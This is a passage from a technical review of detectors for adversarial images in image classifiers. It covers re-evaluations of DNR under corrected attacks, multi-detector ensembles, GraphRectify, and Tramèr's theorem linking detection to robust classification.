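| Comparison | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNR over NR | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| Fast DNR over fast NR | 3 | −1 | 15 |

In a single run with 1,000 test images, the sampling error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the differences of 3 and −1 points could easily be due to chance. The advantage is clear on ImageNet10. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it nearly disappears when RBF networks replace the support vector machines, even though the system still inspects three layers and has a trained σ.

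The comparison also changes both the number of layers and the way the system combines them. A cleaner test of σ would compare DNR with a plain average of the same three layers' scores, but neither research group reports one. The gain of 7 to 14 points therefore comes from the extra layers and the trained combiner together, and σ alone may account for only part of it.

Sotgiu and colleagues describe DNR as slightly better than NR overall. They found that DNR was more accurate on CIFAR-10 at budgets between 0.1 and 1, and on MNIST at 0.5, even though it rejected fewer attack images than NR. DNR made up for this by correctly labelling more of the images it accepted, which it can do because σ supplies the label as well as the rejection.

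### The re-evaluation of DNR

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) developed six checks that detect when an attack has failed for technical reasons, and applied them to DNR and several other published defenses. Four of DNR's seven authors worked on the study. The team attacked DNR on 100 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 8/255, evidently in ℓ∞, as for the other image classifiers in the study.

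| Attack on DNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Re-creation of the original attack | 75% |
| The same attack, corrected | 3% |
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | 2% |
| APGD with a loss based on score differences | 20% |

The 75% comes from the re-creation, not from the DNR paper. Sotgiu and colleagues measured budgets in ℓ2 and varied the step length, whereas the re-creation used 50 steps with a fixed setting. The 75% is better read as the result of a plausible but careless test.

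The re-created attack had two faults. It stopped too early, while the objective was still improving noticeably for all 100 images, and it got trapped in the rejection region. To check for the second fault, Pintor and colleagues removed the limit on ε for ten images, which should guarantee success, but the attack failed on all ten. They corrected the attack by running more steps and making sure that its objective led away from the rejection class.

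The 20% instead arose because the second APGD loss stopped guiding the attack. This loss divides one difference between class scores by another. Far from the training data, DNR's combiner gives every class nearly the same low score, so the divisor is close to zero. A tester who used only this loss would have overestimated DNR's accuracy by 17 or 18 points.

In the same study, an undefended network had an accuracy of 0% and an adversarially trained one 48%, so DNR's 2% or 3% is close to having no defense. The accuracy of a detector by Yu and colleagues fell from 77% to 1% after similar corrections. The loss based on score differences again did badly, leaving the detector's accuracy at 68%.

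The confidence-based defense CCAT scored 90% under both APGD attacks. But the attack also failed on all ten images when ε had no limit, so the 90% is not reliable. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing every check doesn't prove a defense is robust either, because a stronger attack may still exist.

The drop to 3% is consistent with the 53% accuracy that Crecchi and colleagues measured, because their attack budget was much smaller. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, nearly nine times their budget of 0.2. DNR seems to give some protection against tiny changes but practically none at 8/255.

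Still, the re-evaluation is a reason to treat the 0.53 with caution. If flat regions could make one attack fail completely, they may also have weakened the better attack. If so, part of DNR's lead over fast DNR could reflect how hard DNR is to attack with this method rather than how robust it is.

### Whether more detectors help

Several detectors together might be harder to evade than one. He et al. tested this on CIFAR-10 with three detectors not designed to be used together: Feinman et al.'s density detector, Metzen et al.'s subnetwork, and a separate classifier by Gong et al. that learns to tell original images from adversarial ones. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it, which in the framework's terms means that σ returned the highest of the three suspicion scores.

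Carlini and Wagner had already found that each of these detectors, used alone, only slightly increased the change an attacker needs. A study by He and colleagues combined the detectors using Carlini and Wagner's c+1 scores, in which an ordinary class can win only if no detector raises an alarm. The average ℓ2 change needed to fool the network rose from 0.11 with no defense to 0.18 with all three detectors. That is about 60% more, but still invisible and smaller than even the budget of 0.2 in the FADER experiments.

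They then attacked each detector separately and checked whether the resulting images also fooled the other two.

| Attack designed against | Also fools Gong's | Also fools Metzen's | Also fools Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

The density detector adds very little to Gong's and Metzen's detectors, since more than nine in ten images that fool either of them also fool it. Images that fool one of those two are less likely to fool the other, but an attacker who knows about both can target both directly instead of relying on an attack against one to transfer.

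Rejecting an image whenever any detector flags it also increases false alarms. If three detectors each reject 5% of clean images, independently of each other, the system rejects 14.3%. To stay within a 10% quota, each detector could reject only about 3.5%, which makes each one easier to evade.

Combining parts designed to complement each other did not help much either. In feature squeezing, reducing the number of color levels is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing is meant to remove large changes to a few. The table gives the average ℓ2 change the attacks needed.

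| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer color levels only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination required 23% more change to the image than fooling its stronger part alone. On CIFAR-10 it appeared to require less, probably because the attack on that part alone missed some smaller changes that would have worked. Rounding the colors removes the gradient that such attacks follow. The combination is unlikely to be weaker, because an image that passes the combined check gets similar outputs for all its copies, so it should nearly always fool the classifier on the copy with fewer color levels too. The successful CIFAR-10 attacks also looked less suspicious than the original images, with an average disagreement score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

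He and colleagues also attacked Abbasi and Gagné's group of classifiers, which includes specialists on subsets of the classes and treats low agreement as a sign of an attack. On MNIST, they made every relevant specialist vote for the same wrong class. This required an average change of 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier, which is a modest gain.

Defenders reply that a more varied set of detectors should be harder to fool all at once. Craighero and colleagues make this argument for ENAD, which combines three kinds of detector at four layers. They found that a substantial number of adversarial images were caught by only one of two detectors, so the detectors respond to different things. However, the attacks in that experiment were not designed to evade any detector. The researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work and suggest that resisting them may require a different way of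 combining scores.

Another problem with the reply is that ENAD combines its scores with logistic regression, which adds them up, so an attacker does not have to fool every detector. Suppose σ adds three suspicion scores and flags any total above 3, and an ordinary image scores about 0.8 on each detector. An attacked image with scores of 2.6, 0.1 and 0.1 has a total of 2.8 and passes, even though its first score is more than three times that of an ordinary image. Using the highest score instead of the sum would catch this image at any threshold below 2.6.

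Attackers can make an image look less suspicious to simple detectors than clean images do. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four such detectors directly on CIFAR-10, the area under the ROC curve fell to between 0.5% and 3%, so a random attacked image got a less suspicious score than a random clean image at least 97% of the time. An attacker could use such low scores to offset a high score from a detector that is harder to fool. The researchers' signature-guided verifier, which they trained against attacks on itself, kept an area of 79%.

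### Detector-aware tests in 2026

Newer detector papers often include an adaptive attack, but its form has to suit what the detector measures. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical detector that compares a group of incoming images with a group of clean ones. The paper's adaptive attack therefore alters the incoming images together, raising the classifier's error while keeping the measured difference between the groups small.

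Testing a detector on unfamiliar attacks differs from testing it on detector-aware attacks, because an attack can be new to a detector without being designed to evade it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on images from projected gradient descent and tests it on four other attacks without retraining. The detector separated clean and attacked images well in these tests, which measure generalization. The paper rightly treats detector-aware attacks as a separate experiment.

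The most extensive recent test of a detector with a trained σ is of GraphRectify, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far published in October 2026. The detector takes representations from four layers and compresses each to 128 numbers. A small graph network, which serves as σ, models the relations between the four lists and returns the probability that the image is adversarial. When the owner replaces the classifier, the graph network stays the same and only the parts that feed it are retrained. These include an adapter that makes small corrections using the old classifier's representations of the same image, so the system has to run both classifiers on every input.

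The researchers tested three changes of network on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, using attacks targeting the classifier and detector together with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For comparison, they trained a detector of the same design from scratch on the new network. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over all data sets and networks.

| Attack | From scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
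| Fast gradient sign method, 1 step | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.810 | 0.874 |
| Carlini–Wagner style, 40 steps | 0.835 | 0.885 |
| APGD style, 100 steps | 0.877 | 0.912 |
| All four | 0.840 | 0.877 |

Reusing the old detector without adaptation gave an area of 0.299, worse than guessing. The adapter also needs enough data. With 1% of the training images for the new network, GraphRectify did worse than training from scratch (0.764 compared with 0.789), but with 5% or more it did better on average. The gain was largest when the new network came from a different architecture family, where the area rose from 0.781 to 0.850.

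Decisions at a fixed threshold were less impressive than these areas, which look high for a detector under adaptive attack. At a probability threshold of 0.5, GraphRectify correctly classified 70.8% of images as clean or adversarial, and the detector trained from scratch correctly classified 66.5%. Guessing would give 50% if half the images were adversarial.

It is also odd that GraphRectify detected the 100-step attack best and the one-step attack worst, since an attack with more steps should evade a detector at least as well. The attacks' objective may explain this. It weights misleading the classifier and evading the detector equally, so an attack can keep improving its total by making an already wrong classifier more wrong, while the image becomes easier to detect. An attacker who balanced the two aims differently might do considerably better, so the areas in the table are probably too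 favorable to both detectors.

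## Whether a rejection class makes robustness easier to reach

Tramèr proves a limit on how much a rejection class can help, even though noticing an altered image seems easier than working out what it originally showed. If a system with a rejection class is robust at distance ε, it can be turned into a classifier without one that is robust at ε/2, though that classifier may be far too slow to run. The theorem is mainly useful for checking detector results, because researchers know much more about how robust classifiers without a rejection class can get.

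### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let F be a deterministic system that outputs either one of c classes or a rejection. Let d be a metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. Suppose F has a clean error of a and a robust risk with detection of b at distance ε. Then for a share 1 − b of images, F labels the clean image correctly and outputs either the correct class or a rejection for every version altered by up to ε.

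The new classifier, G, handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. If F accepts x̂, G outputs F's class.
2. If F rejects x̂, G searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that F accepts, and outputs F's class for that input.
3. If no such input exists, G picks a class at random.

The theorem states that G's clean error is at most a and its error under attacks of size up to ε/2 is at most b.

For the proof, take an image x of class t on which F is robust at ε, and let an attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If F accepts x̂, it must output t. If F rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and F accepts x. For any accepted input x′ that the search finds,

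d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so F must label x′ as t too. G can therefore be wrong only on images where F was not robust.

Suppose each input is a single number, with a clean image of A at 0 and a clean image of B at 10. F accepts any input within 2 of either image and rejects the rest. F is robust at ε = 7 because an attacker who starts at 0 has to reach 8 before F outputs B. If the attacker moves the image of A to 3.5, F rejects it. G then searches from 0 to 7, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 2, and outputs A. If the attacker moved the image to 5 instead, G would search from 1.5 to 8.5 and might find B first.

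Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips can't turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message. In this comparison, clean images are the valid messages and attacks are the flipped bits.

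The proof uses only F's outputs, so it holds for any multilayer combiner σ, classifier weight α and rejection threshold θ. In the c+1 format, when an image is rejected, G searches nearby for one whose highest class score exceeds its rejection score. The choice of σ, α and θ affects a and b, but G's robust accuracy at 4/255 is always at least as high as F's at 8/255. A 10% false rejection rate makes b at least 10%, so the theorem then can't guarantee G more than 90% robust accuracy.

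The distance has to be a metric, which rules out the usual way of measuring the size of adversarial patches, the visible stickers that some attacks place on an image. If the size of a change is the side of the smallest square that covers it, two stickers five pixels wide in opposite corners of a 32 × 32 image make a change of size 32, although each sticker alone has size 5. The search could therefore add a second sticker to the attacker's and reach an image that F's robustness guarantee doesn't cover.

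### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proves the converse by building a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector searches within ε/2 of each input for a point that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. Suppose the detector accepts an input x̂ that is within ε of x and that the classifier mislabels. The classifier must then give the same wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust at ε/2 on x, which contradicts the assumption.

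Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint between two inputs, which some metrics lack. For example, if distance is the number of changed pixels and two images differ in three pixels, no image is within 1.5 pixels of both. Midpoints do exist under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

Building a detector from a robust classifier this way lowers clean accuracy. A classifier that is right on 95% of clean images and robust on 70% gives a detector that labels only 70% of clean images correctly. Laidlaw and Feizi's constant-distance rule is the same construction when m = ε/2. With a certified classifier, a faster approximation is to reject any input that cannot be certified, but this rejects some inputs unnecessarily.

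### What 14 published detectors implied

Suppose one paper reports a classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and another reports a detector with 90% at 8/255. Most experts would doubt the first result, because the best classifier at the time reached about 79% at 4/255 without extra training data. The theorem implies that they should doubt the second result just as much.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 detection defenses. When a paper did not report robust accuracy, Tramèr derived it from the sum of the false rejection rate, the rate of missed attacks and the clean error. This sum is an upper bound on the risk because every failure involves at least one of the three.

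The results reported for a detector by Miller and colleagues (2019) implied a robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%.

The table shows eight of the 14, including two that passed the test, one by Roth and colleagues and one by Jha and colleagues. The implied accuracies are lower bounds.

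| Detector | Data | Budget ε | Implied classifier at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (ℓ2) | 56% | 10% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 (ℓ2) | 90% | 66% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (ℓ2) | 43% | 36% |
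| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (ℓ2) | 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | 30% | 55% |

The other 12 all implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art, which fits most of them, but for three the margin was 7 points or less. The 14 are also not a random sample, since Tramèr chose them partly because their results were easy to convert.

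Raghuram and colleagues reported missing at most 5% of attacks on handwritten digits at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. This result is impossible on its face, because the budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually substitute that genuine image.

The main explanation is that most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of worst-case robustness. Some of the original researchers may have intended a weaker claim. But even without the theorem, there was good reason to doubt such results, because Carlini and Wagner had already evaded all ten detectors they examined.

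Passing the test is weak evidence of robustness. Under a careless attack, DNR scored 75% at 8/255. That is below the 79% that classifiers reached at 4/255, so DNR would have passed the test, but the corrected attack reduced its score to 3%.

### Certified systems

Certified results don't depend on the strength of an attack, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Tramèr lists a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. By the converse theorem, it yields a slow detector with 39% robust accuracy at 8/255. The fast certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255.

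The table converts the error bounds that Baharlouei and colleagues report into certified accuracies and adds Tramèr's figure at 4/255.

| System | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection class | 39% | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| One rejection class | – | 36.4% | 32.1% |
| Several | – | 38.6% | 35.4% |
| Several, tighter proof | – | 42.5% | 37.2% |

The last row's figures, 42.5% at 8/255 and 37.2% at 16/255, are higher than the classifier's 39% and 33.1% at half those budgets. But they count a rejected clean image as a success, and Tramèr's measure does not. At 16/255 the detector labels only 33.8% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy with detection cannot exceed 33.8%, which is almost the same as the classifier's 33.1%. At 8/255 the detector may be slightly ahead, but the tighter proof was used only for the detector.

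Tramèr warns that the theorem is less significant for certified systems. With unlimited computation, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every permitted image, so a slow classifier with better certificates would not be surprising.

### Does it matter that the classifier is slow?

G is far too slow to run as defined. At 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine brightness levels, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A gradient-guided search would be faster and might sometimes work. On images where F is robust at ε, any accepted input the search found would have the right label, so it could fail only by finding nothing. With RBF detectors, that could easily happen, because the flat regions where attacks on DNR got stuck would also stop this search.

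A detector might therefore be robust even if no practical classifier could be. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation to improve robustness. The main obstacle seems to be a lack of data, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and fails in generalizing to new ones. G needs no more training data than F, and it uses its extra computation only after training, so it should be weaker than a classifier with unlimited computation for training.

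This reply is based on experience with current methods. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which a robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn, and the theorem does not rule out an efficient detector for these tasks. Tramèr doubts that classifying natural images is such a task, because human vision seems to handle small changes to images efficiently.

Limits that hold even for slow classifiers do carry over to detectors. If every classifier with a given clean error has a robust risk of at least b at distance ε, every detector with that clean error has a robust risk of at least b at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2, which does not follow from the theorem.)

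An efficient version of the theorem would settle much of this question, but Tramèr thinks one is unlikely with this kind of search. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove a related equivalence that preserves running time and sets no limit on how much an input may be changed. They compare a defender that must flag inputs the model gets wrong with one that may also give the correct label itself. For classification, either defender can be built from the other. The second can be used to detect errors by comparing its label with the model's and flagging any disagreement. But both defenders may still flag inputs, so the result doesn't produce a classifier without a rejection class.

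The equivalence fails for some generative tasks, where two different answers can both be valid and disagreement doesn't indicate an error. In a later version of the paper, Gluch and Goldwasser also cite mixed evidence on whether extra computation after training improves robustness. In a 2022 evaluation, none of the image defenses that do extra computation on each input improved on ordinary defenses, while in a 2025 study, reasoning models usually became more robust when they had more time to compute. The 2025 result makes Tramèr's assumption less certain than it was in 2022, although the study tested language models.

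### What a doubled radius is worth

Tramèr concludes that a rejection option does not help robustness, or at least not much. But a factor of two in the radius can matter a lot. On CIFAR-10, the slow detector built from the classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would have 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier cited at 8/255 in *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had 66.6%.

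The consistency check in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* is a practical version of the converse construction, with a short attack in place of the full search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 57.1% robust accuracy with detection, compared with 50.0% for a confidence threshold on the same kind of network. Both figures come from attacks designed for each defense; AutoAttack alone would have given 61.5% for the consistency check. The check gets only part of the possible gain because it searches only to a distance of about 1.4/255, since a search to 4/255 would reject too many clean images.

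The gain also shrinks if the system has to label slightly altered images instead of rejecting them. For two classes, *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* considers a system that rejects everything within m of a classifier's boundary and must label all changes up to qε correctly. Its error is at most the classifier's robust error at the larger of

qε + m and ε − m

The best choice is m = (1 − q)ε/2, which makes both equal to (1 + q)ε/2. At q = 0 this is ε/2, as in Tramèr's theorem. At q = 0.25, a system with a budget of 8/255 needs a classifier that is robust at 5/255. At q = 1, rejection gives no advantage. The paper proves that no system can beat the bound on every data set.

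Rejection may help more when combined with other changes. Palumbo and colleagues study transduction, in which the learner sees the unlabeled test images, including attacked ones, before choosing its model. They use Tramèr's converse construction with a rejection distance of ε/3. Known guarantees for transduction alone require a classifier that makes no errors at 2ε, and adding rejection reduces this distance to 2ε/3. The guarantee does not apply if the method fails to find a suitable model.

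Their practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which they compare with 66.6% for classifiers at the same budget. The theorem assumes a fixed system, so it doesn't strictly apply here, but by its logic the fairer comparison is with the 79% that classifiers reach at 4/255. The result is below that figure, so it is not a breakthrough by that standard.

An owner may also want a rejection class for purposes other than worst-case robustness. Raghuram and colleagues describe sending flagged inputs to an expert, either a person or another system. This can be worthwhile for unfamiliar objects, ordinary mistakes and attackers who know nothing about the detector. The theorem does not limit these benefits, but a detector built for them needs to be tested on those kinds of input, and good results on such tests are not evidence of robustness against an adaptive attack.
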